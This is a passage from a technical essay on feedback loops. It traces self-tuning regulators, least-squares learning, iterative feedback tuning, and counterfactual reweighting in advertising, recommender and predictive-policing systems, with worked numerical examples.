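Engineers call the second step certainty equivalence, because it treats the estimate as certain.

An example of the same form as Åström's uses the furnace with memory, with a = 0.9 and g = 0.5. This time, half of every shock returns one reading later, as a lasting draught might:

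y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + 0.5 u(t−1) + e(t) + 0.5 e(t−1)

The aim is to minimize the variance of the temperature. No controller can react to e(t) before it happens, so the variance cannot fall below 1, the variance of the shocks. A thermostat with gain 2.8 reaches this minimum. With this gain, the coefficient on the previous temperature is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, which cancels the half of the previous shock that returns and leaves y(t) = e(t).

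The regulator works with a cruder model. It assumes that a unit of fuel raises the temperature by 1, ignores the returning shock, and estimates a single number A:

y(t) = A y(t−1) + u(t−1) + error

It then sets the gain to A, which would cancel the effect of the last temperature if the model were true. After the thermostat has run for a long time at gain k, the regression gives A = k + ρ, because u(t−1) = −k y(t−1), where ρ is the correlation between one temperature and the next. At a gain of 1, ρ is 0.65, so the next gain is 1.65. The gains after that are 2.10, 2.40 and 2.58, approaching 2.8. At 2.8, successive temperatures are uncorrelated, and the regression returns the gain already in use.

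The regulator thus ends with an estimate of 2.8 for a coefficient whose true value is 0.9, yet its gain is the best possible. An engineer who knew a and g exactly but overlooked the lasting draught would choose a gain of 1.8 and get a variance of 1.25. The bias helps because it includes the part of the draught that the thermostat should counteract.

In *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, Åström and Wittenmark (1973) proved two theorems about this behaviour for plants with one input and one output. If the estimates converge, then under weak assumptions about the plant, certain correlations of the output with its own past and with past inputs vanish. If the plant is also linear, of any order, the controller is the minimum-variance one that an engineer would compute from the true parameters. They found this "somewhat surprising" because the least-squares estimate is biased.

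Convergence itself is harder to establish, because the plant, the estimator and the changing controller together form a nonlinear random system. Lennart Ljung simplified the problem by using the fact that each new reading moves the estimate less as the log grows, so the random fluctuations average out while the estimate hardly changes. The estimate then follows a differential equation in which its rate of change at any value is the average correction at that value. For the furnace, the average correction is ρ, which is positive when the gain is below 2.8 and negative when it is above, so the estimate moves toward 2.8 from either side. According to Åström, Ljung used such equations to construct convergence proofs and also examples in which the estimates never settle.

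The regulators worked well enough for industry. By 1975 engineers had tried self-tuning on a paper machine, an ore crusher and a supertanker, where it had served as the autopilot for more than a year. The simplest version took no more than 30 lines of Fortran. The most common mistake Åström saw was attaching a self-tuner to a control design that would have failed even with known parameters.

### Settling on a wrong model

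In the furnace example, the model is wrong but the gain is right. For other plants and goals, the gain can be wrong too.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains*, studied plants that move at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The engineer has a finite list of candidate models and a control law for each. At every step, the controller uses the law for the candidate that makes the data so far most probable. If the true model is on the list, the estimate converges, but possibly to a false candidate. That candidate is guaranteed to behave identically to the true plant under the law the controller has settled on, but may differ completely under any other law.

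A hypothetical platform with two thumbnails for a video shows how this happens. The platform knows that 50 per cent of viewers click on the plain thumbnail. It has two candidate models for the colourful one. One correctly predicts that 80 per cent of viewers will click, and the other predicts 30 per cent. The platform starts with the 80 per cent model and shows the colourful thumbnail. One time in five, the first viewer doesn't click. The 30 per cent model then becomes the more likely one, because it gives a missed click a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.2 under the 80 per cent model. The platform switches to the plain thumbnail, on which the two models agree, so no later data can reverse the decision. A click followed by a missed click has the same effect, so the platform gets stuck with the plain thumbnail in more than a third of cases.

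A controller can get stuck in the same way on a linear plant. Campi and Kumar (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System*, trace this result to a 1983 paper by Kumar. In that paper, a least-squares controller choosing from a finite list of models can settle on a wrong one and perform worse forever. The furnace with memory, again with white-noise shocks, is an example without a finite list. Suppose fuel is now expensive, so the engineer wants to minimise the variance of the temperature plus the variance of the fuel supply. Each row of the table gives a belief about the furnace, the gain that would be best if the belief were true, and the result of using that gain on the real furnace.

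| Believed a | Believed g | Best gain for that belief | Predicted coefficient on the last temperature | Coefficient in the log | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (true) | 0.50 (true) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 2.12 |
| 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.38 |
| 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.89 |

Each of the three beliefs agrees with the log it produces. In the bottom row, the controller treats fuel as nearly useless and supplies little of it, so the log never shows how well fuel works. The cost is 36 per cent above the minimum. Gains between these values also have matching false beliefs.

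Minimum-variance control avoids this problem because the log shows whether its goal has been met. For any estimates of a and g, the best gain for that goal makes the predicted coefficient, a − gk, zero. If the coefficient in the log is also zero, then 0.9 − 0.5k = 0, so k is 1.8, the correct gain. When fuel has a cost, the best coefficient depends on a and g separately, but a log recorded at a single gain can only be used to estimate a − gk.

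Kumar (1984), in *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?*, used Ljung's differential equations to argue that the success of minimum-variance control is a special case, and that self-tuning generally fails once the cost includes the input. Lin, Kumar and Seidman (1985) reached the same conclusion, according to the summary in Filipovic (2005), *Stochastic Multivariable Self-Tuning Tracker for Non-Gaussian Systems*. Both the 1984 and 1985 papers make an exception for plants with a large enough delay. Even a minimum-variance controller must know the coefficients of the noise model to make the output follow a moving target, though it doesn't need them to hold the output at a fixed level. Kumar and Praly (1987) call this difficulty well known and establish conditions under which a self-tuning controller identifies the extra coefficients.

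A self-tuning controller changes its gain while it learns, and these changes make it possible to distinguish a from g. But they shrink as the estimate settles, and may shrink so quickly that the information about g stays bounded however long the log grows. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, state that for nearly all linear plants with a fully observed state, the least-squares estimate converges and is correct in every direction in which information keeps accumulating, though error may persist in the others.

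One remedy is to disturb the input now and then, weakly or rarely enough that the long-run average cost doesn't rise. Campi and Kumar preferred another, which relies on the fact that both false beliefs in the table imply a best achievable cost above the true minimum of 2.12. A false model that matches the loop correctly predicts the actual cost of its own gain, and no gain can achieve a cost below the minimum on the real furnace. When least squares settles on a false model, it therefore overestimates the lowest achievable cost.

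Their estimator corrects for this by minimising

sum of squared prediction errors + μ(t) × (best achievable cost under the model)

The weight μ(t) grows without limit, but more slowly than the logarithm of the number of readings. It eventually outweighs any advantage that the model in the table's middle row gained by chance, because that model's penalty is 2.38 μ(t) and the true model's is 2.12 μ(t). The growth is also slow enough that the estimates must still fit the observed loop. Campi and Kumar proved that the long-run average cost then equals the minimum, provided that the true parameters lie in a known bounded region. Favouring optimistic models helps because a mistaken one leads to the actions that expose it, while a mistaken pessimistic model can go untested indefinitely. In the thumbnail example, a preference for the more promising model would make the platform show the colourful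 thumbnail again. If only 30 per cent of viewers clicked on it, the new data would soon show that.

The method has practical drawbacks. The estimator has to search over all models using the whole log, with no simple formula for updating the last estimate. The controller must also observe the plant's full state.

### Drift, bursts and missing dynamics

In the early 1980s theorists proved that some adaptive controllers keep the plant stable and perform optimally in the long run. Filipovic credits Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines (1981) with such a proof for minimum-variance control. The theory assumed that the plant had constant parameters and a known upper limit on its order. In practice, parameters change as a furnace wears out or a ship takes on cargo, so engineers usually make the estimator discount old data, which creates a new problem.

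If every reading loses 1 per cent of its weight each time a new one arrives, its weight falls below 1 per cent of the original after 500 readings. If the furnace has run quietly at a gain of 1.8 throughout, the estimator retains almost no information beyond a − 1.8g = 0. The estimates can then drift among all the pairs with a = 1.8g. At first this does no harm, because a minimum-variance controller sets its gain to a/g, which is 1.8 for every such pair.

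The ratio becomes extremely sensitive when the estimates are near zero. If the estimate of g has drifted to 0.01 and noise makes the estimate of a 0.04 instead of 0.018, the gain jumps to 4. The coefficient on the last temperature becomes 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the temperature swings from one side of its setting to the other, and each swing is 10 per cent larger than the one before. These swings provide enough information for the estimator to soon recover good values of a and g. The thermostat then steadies the temperature, and the forgetting starts again.

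Engineers call such episodes bursts. In *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (1985), Brian Anderson attributed them to input that varies too little. Bursting is hard to diagnose because the plant may have run perfectly for months beforehand, and this good regulation causes the burst.

An outside signal prevents the drift but permanently disturbs the product. The alternatives modify the estimator. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) has a chapter on making estimation robust. Its methods include a dead zone, which stops the updating when prediction errors are small enough to be noise, and projection, which keeps the estimates inside a region the engineer considers plausible. In the furnace example, requiring g to be at least 0.2 would have prevented the gain of 4.

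The other weakness that emerged in these years was the assumption about the plant's order. Suppose fuel takes one step longer to reach the furnace than the model assumes. The modelled furnace is stable up to a gain of 3.8, but the real one only up to 2. The minimum-variance gain of 1.8 is safe on both, but if an adaptive controller's gain drifts up to 2.5 while it is learning, the real furnace becomes unstable.

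Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed this in simulations that became notorious in the field. Their controllers assumed a plant with a single slow lag. The feedback loop around such a plant is stable at any positive gain, and the existing proofs guaranteed stability. The simulated plant also had a fast, heavily damped component that an engineer might reasonably leave out of the model, and this made the loop unstable at a gain of about 17. A small, persistent sine wave in the measured output was enough to push the gain past that limit. The controller changed its gain in proportion to a product of error and output. The sine wave appeared in both, so the product included its square, which is never negative, and the gain rose slowly for as long as the sine wave lasted.

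A stability proof that holds only for plants of exactly the assumed form does not apply to real plants, which never match that form exactly. Later work recovered part of the guarantee. Filipovic mentions a result by Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989), in which a minimum-variance adaptive controller is optimal for plants of the ideal form and remains stable for plants sufficiently close to it.

### Least-squares learning in economics

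Economists also used Ljung's differential equation to study a question left open in 1954, when Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a correct public forecast exists under certain conditions, but not how anyone would find it. By the 1980s, most macroeconomic models assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's expectations are correct on average given how the economy works. In *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models* (1989), Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent examined whether people who forecast by ordinary regression would come to hold such expectations.

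Their people run a regression on past data, forecast with it and act on the forecast. The actions affect the economy and so produce the next observation. For any forecasting rule β that people use, let T(β) be the rule that would forecast best while they are using β. In a rational expectations equilibrium, T(β) = β. Ljung's method turns the sequence of regressions into a differential equation, and near an equilibrium its stability depends on a simple version:

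dβ/dτ = T(β) − β

Here τ is a rescaled time that runs more slowly as data accumulate. The equilibrium is locally stable if every eigenvalue of the derivative of T there has a real part below 1. Learning then converges to it, provided that a projection facility brings the estimates back whenever they stray too far. If some eigenvalue has a real part above 1, learning does not converge to that equilibrium. The projection facility has attracted criticism because it's hard to say who in a real economy would operate it.

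In the running example, T(p) = s + b p, and the condition is b < 1. This is weaker than the condition for retraining on the latest round, which requires b to lie between −1 and 1. With s = 5 and b = −1.5, retraining from a first forecast of 1.9 moved further from the correct forecast of 2 each round. A forecaster who instead publishes the average of all past outcomes goes from 1.9 to 2.15, then to 1.96, 1.994 and 1.998. Averaging damps the overshoot because each new outcome has less influence than the one before.

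Averaging cannot help when b is above 1, because the error then keeps its sign and grows. It is also slow when b is just below 1, because the distance from the resting point shrinks roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power b − 1. With b = 0.9, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed, whereas retraining on the latest round alone would halve it in seven. The amount of old data kept therefore affects whether a loop settles, as well as how quickly it adapts.

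Like the successful pollster, people who have learned to forecast correctly may still not know how far their forecasts shape the outcome.

### Alternating identification and redesign

In the 1990s many control researchers slowed down the self-tuning loop. An engineer ran the plant for a while under the current controller, fitted a model to the log, used the model to design and install a new controller, and repeated the cycle. She could inspect every model before using it, which avoided the sudden bursts. A simple model of a complicated plant cannot be accurate everywhere, but researchers also argued that data from a working loop would make it accurate in the conditions that mattered for control. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) noted in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* that most of the arguments for this were heuristic and rested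 on simulations.

The cycle can settle on a controller that is not the best one. In the example of the furnace with the lasting draught, fuel use and temperature variation again count equally. Suppose the engineer knows that g is 0.5, so she cannot confuse it with a. She estimates a by regression, wrongly treating the draught as white noise, and computes the best gain for her estimate.

The best proportional gain for the real furnace is about 0.78, with a cost of 3.83. Suppose she starts there. Her first redesign gives a gain of 0.98, the next gives 1.07, and the cycle settles at about 1.13, where the cost is 4.06. Following the procedure correctly has moved her away from the best gain and raised the cost by 6 per cent.

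At a gain of 1.13, her model reproduces the correlation between successive temperatures perfectly, but it incorrectly predicts how that correlation would change if she altered the gain, and the design step depends on that prediction. The design step minimises the cost while holding the model fixed, although the best-fitting model changes with the gain. The gain at which the cycle settles therefore solves a different equation from the gain that minimises the real cost. Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers examined this gap in a 1995 conference paper on the optimality and sub-optimality of iterative schemes, and machine learning researchers later encountered it as the difference between stable and optimal models.

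The same three researchers had proposed an alternative a year earlier, which became known as iterative feedback tuning. It does without a model of the plant and measures how the cost changes as the controller's parameters change. For the thermostat, each round takes two experiments:

1. Run the furnace normally at gain k, and record the temperature y₁ and fuel supply u₁.
2. Run it again at the same gain, but add −y₁ to the fuel, replaying the first recording with its sign reversed. Record y₂ and u₂.

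A slightly higher gain would have removed a little extra fuel in proportion to the temperature at each moment, and the second experiment does just that. In a linear loop, y₂ therefore equals the derivative of y₁ with respect to k, plus noise from the second run's own draughts. Likewise, u₂ is the derivative of u₁ plus noise. The slope of the cost is then approximately

2 × average of (y₁ y₂ + u₁ u₂)

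The new draughts are independent of the old ones, so their effect averages out. At a gain of 1.13 the slope is about 1.2, so the engineer reduces the gain, and small steps downhill bring her to 0.78. A controller with many parameters needs no more of these experiments than a controller with one, because she can compute all the derivatives by filtering the same recordings.

Iterative feedback tuning needs excitation, like every other method, and gets it from a second run that uses data recorded in the first as its reference signal. This second run disturbs production, and the estimated gradient is noisy. The steps must be small enough to keep the loop stable, and the method can stop at a local minimum. However, it seeks to minimize the actual control criterion, so an incorrect disturbance model no longer matters.

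### When closed-loop data are better for design

Hjalmarsson and colleagues gave conditions under which an engineer designing a controller should prefer closed-loop data, which engineers had long merely tolerated. They measured performance by comparing the plant's output under the ideal controller, computed from the true plant, with its output under the controller computed from an estimated model, and sought the experiment that minimizes the variance of the difference.

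Their theorem requires that

- the plant is linear and belongs to the family of models, so that noise is the only source of error;
- the engineer uses the direct method and estimates the noise model along with the plant;
- the ideal controller at each frequency is a smooth function of the plant and the noise at that same frequency, and depends on both.

Under these conditions the best experiment is always a closed-loop one, whatever the power of the outside signal, provided that the plant is identifiable. The argument uses Ljung's approximation for models of high order. If the best controller for the experiment, C*, keeps the plant stable, then the variance of the error in the designed controller at each frequency is approximately

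(n/N) |H|² ( |F_H|² + (σ²/φ) |F_G G + F_H H|² |C − C*|² )

Here n is the order of the model, N the number of observations, G the plant, H the noise model and σ² the variance of the shocks. F_G and F_H measure how strongly the design responds to changes in G and H. C is the controller used during the experiment, and φ is the power of the outside signal. When C = C*, the last term vanishes however weak the signal is. In an open-loop experiment C = 0, so the last term remains. For signals of equal power, a closed-loop experiment therefore performs better at any frequency where C is closer to C* than zero is. If C and C* are both positive constant gains, this holds for any C below 2C*.

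For minimum-variance control, and for designs that give the loop a prescribed response, C* is the ideal controller itself. An engineer does not know the ideal controller before the experiment, but can approximate it by collecting some data in open loop, designing a provisional controller, and collecting the rest with that controller running. Hjalmarsson and colleagues proved that with enough data this two-stage plan beats an open-loop experiment of the same total length.

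They tested it on a simulated second-order plant with 1,000 observations per experiment. With an outside signal of variance 1, open-loop data led to 14 times as much performance loss as data collected under the ideal controller. With a variance of 0.1, the ratio was 74. These ratios overstate the advantage of the closed loop, because its feedback made the input vary about 9 and 54 times as much as in open loop. With equal input variance, the improvement was still more than 50 per cent. The two-stage plan did almost as well as the ideal experiment for most divisions of time between the stages. When the open-loop stage was too short, however, the provisional controller sometimes made the plant unstable, and the reported averages exclude those runs.

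In the furnace example with white-noise shocks, the advantage arises because a minimum-variance design needs only the ratio a/g. At the ideal gain of 1.8, the log fits every plant with a/g = 1.8 equally well, but all of these plants lead to the same design. With 1,000 readings and an outside signal of variance 1, the standard error of the designed gain is about 0.06 in closed loop and 0.12 in open loop. An open-loop experiment with as much fuel variation as the closed loop would also achieve 0.06, but the temperature variance would be 11.9 instead of 1.25.

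The third condition excludes some common designs. Hjalmarsson and colleagues state that controllers which minimise a weighted sum of output and input variance do not in general satisfy it, and these are the designs for which self-tuning can settle on a wrong model. A log that is good for redesigning a controller may also be poor for predicting what would happen without one. If the outside signal at the ideal gain has a variance of only 0.01, 1,000 readings still determine the designed gain to within about 0.06. But the estimate of g, whose true value is 0.5, has a standard error of about 0.32, so the engineer would know how to set the thermostat without knowing much about the fuel's effect.

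## Feedback in advertising, recommendation and policing systems, 2012–2020

Companies that ran search engines and recommenders in the 2010s needed good estimates of how people responded to their systems, because staff kept asking what effect a change would have.

One early attempt to use control theory left that question aside. Jambor, Wang and Lathia (2012), in *Using Control Theory for Stable and Efficient Recommender Systems*, treated the recommender itself as the plant. The output y is its prediction error, and the input u is the number of new ratings in its training data. They modelled the relation on a weight attached to a spring and a damper, which in daily steps gives

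y(t+1) = [r / (r + k)] y(t) + [1 / (r + k)] u(t) + e(t)

This has the same form as the furnace with memory, with a = r / (r + k) and g = 1 / (r + k). They added random variation to the input, as an engineer would, to estimate r and k better. A standard industrial controller then adjusts u according to the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, to keep accuracy near a chosen level without needless retraining.

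Their loop has a reference value, which ordinary retraining lacks. But it leaves out the audience's response, because the experiments used a standard set of recorded ratings, which recommendations cannot change.

### Reweighting an advertising log

A search engine's advertising system estimates how likely each ad is to be clicked, combines the estimate with the advertiser's bid into a score, and gives the highest-scoring ads the prominent "mainline" positions. Ads that score below a minimum, called the reserve, can only appear in the sidebar. These placements affect clicks and later bids, and they change the data used to train the next click model.

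Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studied this loop at Microsoft's Bing and showed how misleading its log could be. They used two groups of 2,000 result pages to test whether the second mainline ad gets more clicks when the top ad is strong. The table gives the second ad's click rate.

| Estimated click rate of top ad | All pages | Pages where the second ad's estimate is low | Pages where the second ad's estimate is high |
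|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

A strong top ad seems to help overall but to hurt within each column. This is probably because people who are shopping click more on every ad, and their searches also bring up ads with high estimates. The searcher's intention therefore affects both the input and the output, as the draught does in the furnace. Splitting the pages by the second estimate removes some of this effect, but nobody can tell from the log how much remains.

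They solved this by randomising part of the system, recording the probabilities, and reweighting the results. Suppose a video platform places a video either at the top of the screen or lower down, and half of its visitors are fans of the video's series. The ranking rule doesn't have fan status as an input, but it uses viewing history, which happens to separate the two groups. It shows the video at the top with probability 0.8 for fans and 0.2 for others.

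| Visitor | Placement | Visits | Average minutes | Probability of this placement | Weight for "always top" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | top | 400 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Fan | lower | 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Other | top | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Other | lower | 400 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The top placement adds one minute for everyone. A plain comparison gives 5.2 minutes at the top and 1.8 lower down, a difference of 3.4, because most of the people who saw the video at the top were fans. To estimate what would happen if the platform always used the top placement, the analyst weights each visit by its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one:

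estimate = (1/n) × sum of yᵢ P*(aᵢ | xᵢ) / P(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the outcome of visit i, aᵢ is the action, xᵢ is the information the system had when it chose the action, and P and P* are the old and new rules. The estimate is (400 × 6 × 1.25 + 100 × 2 × 5) / 1,000 = 4 minutes. The same calculation for "always lower" gives 3 minutes, so the estimated difference is one minute, which is correct.

The analyst doesn't need a model of the viewers, but she must know the controller's rule for placing the video. If the log wrongly recorded a non-fan's chance of seeing the video at the top as 0.25, the first estimate would fall to 3.8. The rule must also be random, because if fans always got the top placement, the log would contain no visits showing what they do when the video isn't at the top.

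A system that randomizes only a little may still log too few useful records. An action with a probability of 0.01 may get a weight of 100, so a few visits can dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues therefore gave zero weight to records whose weights exceeded a limit, and calculated how much this could change the estimate. If outcomes lie between 0 and 10 minutes and the remaining weights average 0.9, the missing part contributes between 0 and 1 minute. They reported this uncertainty separately from sampling error. More data of the same kind reduces the sampling error, but a wide range for the missing part calls for a different experiment, with more excitation where the log has few records.

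They tested the method on live traffic by multiplying the mainline reserves by a random number, usually between about half and 1.7, on 22 million result pages over five weeks. From these pages they estimated how many ads and clicks, and how much revenue, other reserve levels would produce. Meanwhile, a separate share of the traffic had reserves about 18 per cent lower, and its results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of mainline ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

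A further improvement used the fact that users see only the page of ads, not the scores behind it. When many values of the random multiplier would have produced the same page, the analyst can compare the page's probabilities under the two rules instead of the exact multiplier's. This makes the weights less extreme, so the same log supports estimates over a wider range of reserves.

The experiment measured one pass through the loop. Bing assigned individual page views to the test at random, regardless of who was searching, so that users would have little chance to adapt to a particular reserve level. The estimates also assume that advertisers keep their bids unchanged. For slower reactions, Bottou and colleagues proposed an equilibrium analysis. If the search engine changes a setting so gradually that advertisers have always finished adjusting, the effect of a further small change can be estimated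 from data on the settled system. This analysis assumes that advertisers know their expected clicks and costs and bid in their own best interest. In the running example, raising the baseline s by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the average outcome while the prediction stays fixed, but adds 0.1 / (1 − b), or 0.2 when b = 0.5, after retraining has settled.

### What causal inference and bandits already offered

Much of this was already known in other fields. Statisticians call the searcher's intention a confounder and had used similar weights since 1952, when Horvitz and Thompson proposed dividing each survey response by the respondent's chance of selection. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed the do-calculus, a set of rules for deciding which effects an analyst can work out from a causal diagram and observational data. Bottou and colleagues preferred simpler methods because the do-calculus often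 combines estimated probabilities in ways that magnify estimation errors.

Machine learning also had bandit algorithms, which learn the rewards of several actions while choosing among them. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to the average reward of rarely tried actions and picks the action with the highest total. It would have gone back to the colourful thumbnail that the adaptive controller abandoned after one missed click, for much the same reason as Campi and Kumar's optimistic estimator. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, randomly draws a reward for each action from its current probability distribution and picks the action with the highest draw.

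Bandit algorithms provide their own excitation. In their standard form, though, they assume that showing someone an item doesn't change how much that person will like it later. Reinforcement learning allows for such changes by adding a state that depends on past actions. On a video platform, this state would have to include the viewer's tastes, which nobody observes directly.

### Inferring influence from ratings alone

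Published film-rating datasets usually lack placement probabilities, so they cannot be reweighted. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked whether it was still possible to tell from a single table of users' ratings how much a recommender had shaped them. They acknowledged that this requires strong assumptions, because any rating could equally reflect the user's own taste.

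In their model, the recommender infers ratings from the similarities between items, and users adopt a fraction of them, governed by a number α. After several simplifications, feedback strengthens each pattern in the table, such as a shared liking for horror films, without changing its shape. If σ is the strength of a pattern after suitable scaling, then

σ_observed = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²)

This is the resting point s / (1 − b) again, with the true strength as the baseline s and α σ_true² as the feedback strength b. With α = 1, a true strength of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and an analyst who knows α can reverse the calculation. But a true strength of 0.64 with α = 0.1 also becomes 0.67. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for every real dataset because that value separated recommended items most clearly in simulations. Their results can therefore rank datasets by apparent influence, but they don't measure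 the feedback strength b.

Sinha and colleagues score each dataset by the fraction of ratings that seem affected. The score was 0.04 to 0.05 for two sets of joke ratings collected without a recommender, 0.27 for Netflix and 0.28 to 0.38 for three versions of the MovieLens film ratings. The most useful check came from MusicLab, an online music experiment, where the score was 0.15 when participants could see how often others had downloaded each song and 0.11 when they could not. The score was higher with visible counts, as expected, but the 0.11 without them shows that the method can report influence where there should be little. Sinha and colleagues took Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommendations matched users' tastes better than MovieLens's did, but Netflix could also have scored lower because users mostly ignored its recommendations.

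### Predictive policing as an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the controller as an urn that determines which of two areas an officer visits each day. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. The officer draws a ball, visits the corresponding area and returns the ball. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

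Suppose the probability of discovering a crime on a visit is λ_A in one area and λ_B in the other. The share x of red balls then tends to follow

dx/dτ = (λ_A − λ_B) x (1 − x)

Ensign and colleagues used a theorem that Henrik Renlund had proved by stochastic approximation, which is also the theory behind Ljung's differential equation. If the crime rates differ at all, the officer ends up spending practically all her time in the area with more crime. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, for example, the share of her visits that go to the second area tends to 100 per cent, although that area has only 52 per cent of the crime. If the rates are equal, the right-hand side is zero and early chance events decide the outcome. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is then equally likely.

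These results describe the limit, which the urn can approach extremely slowly. Without random variation, the number of balls for one area grows as a power of the number for the other, with an exponent equal to the ratio of their crime rates. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour needs about 30 billion recorded crimes in the higher-crime area before that area has 90 per cent of the balls. If one area has twice the crime rate of the other, 81 are enough. For areas with similar rates, chance in the early draws is therefore a more realistic concern than complete runaway.

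The simulations used estimated drug crime in Oakland, California, and a record of past incidents there. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the urn started with 609 and 379 balls. Their estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day, so an allocation proportional to crime would send 56.7 per cent of the police to the first. Over 1,000 simulated days, the allocation shifted until all the police went there. Each ball also had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that trains on recent data. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without this removal. Removing balls also means that an area can lose its last one, after which the police never visit it again and cannot discover crime that would justify sending them back.

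Crimes that residents report make the allocation of police more accurate because they enter the record regardless of where the police are. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula for the limit gives the first area 60 per cent of the police, much closer to the correct 56.7 per cent.

The proposed remedy is to discard some discovered crimes at random, keeping each with a probability equal to the other area's share of police visits. If 90 per cent of visits go to A and the crime rates are equal, police discover nine times as many crimes in A as in B, but only one in ten of A's discoveries is kept, compared with nine in ten of B's. Crimes from both areas then enter the record at the same rate. This method reweights the data by known action probabilities, but it does so by deleting discoveries, 82 per cent of them in this example. Ensign and colleagues also applied it to the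 input of PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime makes others more likely for a time. In 300 simulated years of deployment, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the right ratio, while the uncorrected ones varied greatly from run to run.

The remedy assumes that discoveries and reports both follow the true crime rate. If officers more readily record the same behaviour in one area than in the other, equalising the number of visits does not remove that difference. The model also leaves out any effect of policing on crime. In the running example's terms, b is zero, so the plant does not respond and the feedback passes entirely through what the police observe.

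### Viewers who become more alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, made the same kind of assumption about recommenders. Their viewers have fixed tastes, so the loop can change only what they watch. Each simulated world has 100 viewers and gains ten new items per round. Each viewer picks one item per round, without repeats. The simulation compares four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system given everyone's tastes.

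Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two viewers' choices are by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten videos, five of them the same, score 5/15. The ideal system also produces some overlap, because some people like the same things, so the relevant measure is how far a system's overlap exceeds that level.

When the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, similarity among viewers rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90, all except the random system pushed similarity above the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain for viewers. Viewers whose behaviour converged more also tended to get less out of the system. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data reduced similarity and made viewers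 better off.

Some of this effect comes from how the simulated viewers choose. They multiply their own estimate of an item's value by its position on the list raised to the power −0.8. The second item must therefore seem 1.74 times as good as the first to be chosen over it, even though these viewers know nearly all of each item's value in advance. Chaney and colleagues say that other position effects gave the same results, but viewers who search for what they want would weaken the loop. The two training schedules also differ in both the number of retraining rounds and the amount of initial data, since the recommenders that trained once had five times as much data from before the loop closed.

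If viewers' tastes are fixed, random recommendations provide an input that is independent of the feedback loop. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a small example in which a recommender wrongly infers that two viewers have the same preferences, a mistake that random recommendations avoid. Since few viewers want random films, the paper proposes that the recommender instead estimate the ratings that would follow if it set the recommendations by intervention. This avoids the need to show viewers random films, but the result then depends on a causal model of the loop.

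### When exposure changes taste

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the plant itself move. They call a viewer's interests degenerate if they drift arbitrarily far from where they started. In the simplest case, interest μ in an item changes at each showing according to

μ(t+1) = (1 + k) μ(t) + c

This is the retraining equation with 1 + k in place of b, so interest settles if k lies between −2 and 0 and grows without limit if k is positive.

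The paper describes the conditions for its theorems on random changes as mild. One theorem requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below. Under that condition, interest will eventually exceed any given bound, but it may still be extreme only rarely. A well-regulated furnace with normally distributed shocks meets the same condition, and its temperature will also eventually exceed any bound, although it nearly always stays close to its setting. The stronger theorem, in which interest goes to an extreme and stays there, requires that large interest moves further from the middle on average. This assumes that people react to exposure by becoming more extreme, which only data on real people could support.

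In the simulation, a recommender shows one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. She is more likely to click on an item the more it interests her. A click adds a small random amount δ, which may be negative, to her interest in the item, and ignoring the item subtracts δ. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but under this rule that happens only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, clicks reduce interest and pull it back towards zero.

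Averaged over 30 runs, interests moved fastest under a system that was given every δ and always showed the items with the largest values. A system given the user's current interests came next, followed by Thompson sampling, UCB and random recommendations. Adding a little noise to the second system sped up the drift, because it then showed some items to which the user responded more strongly. Larger amounts slowed the drift. More exploration and a steady supply of new items both helped, the latter because no item had to appear indefinitely.

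Random recommendations only slowed the drift here. When an outside signal disturbs a furnace, the effect fades as the furnace cools. In this model, however, each showing can push a viewer's interest further in the direction it has already taken, so an experiment that measures her interests also changes them. Reweighting would still correctly estimate the immediate effect of a placement, but not the tastes that the new rule would create over the following months.

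### Tests on real platforms

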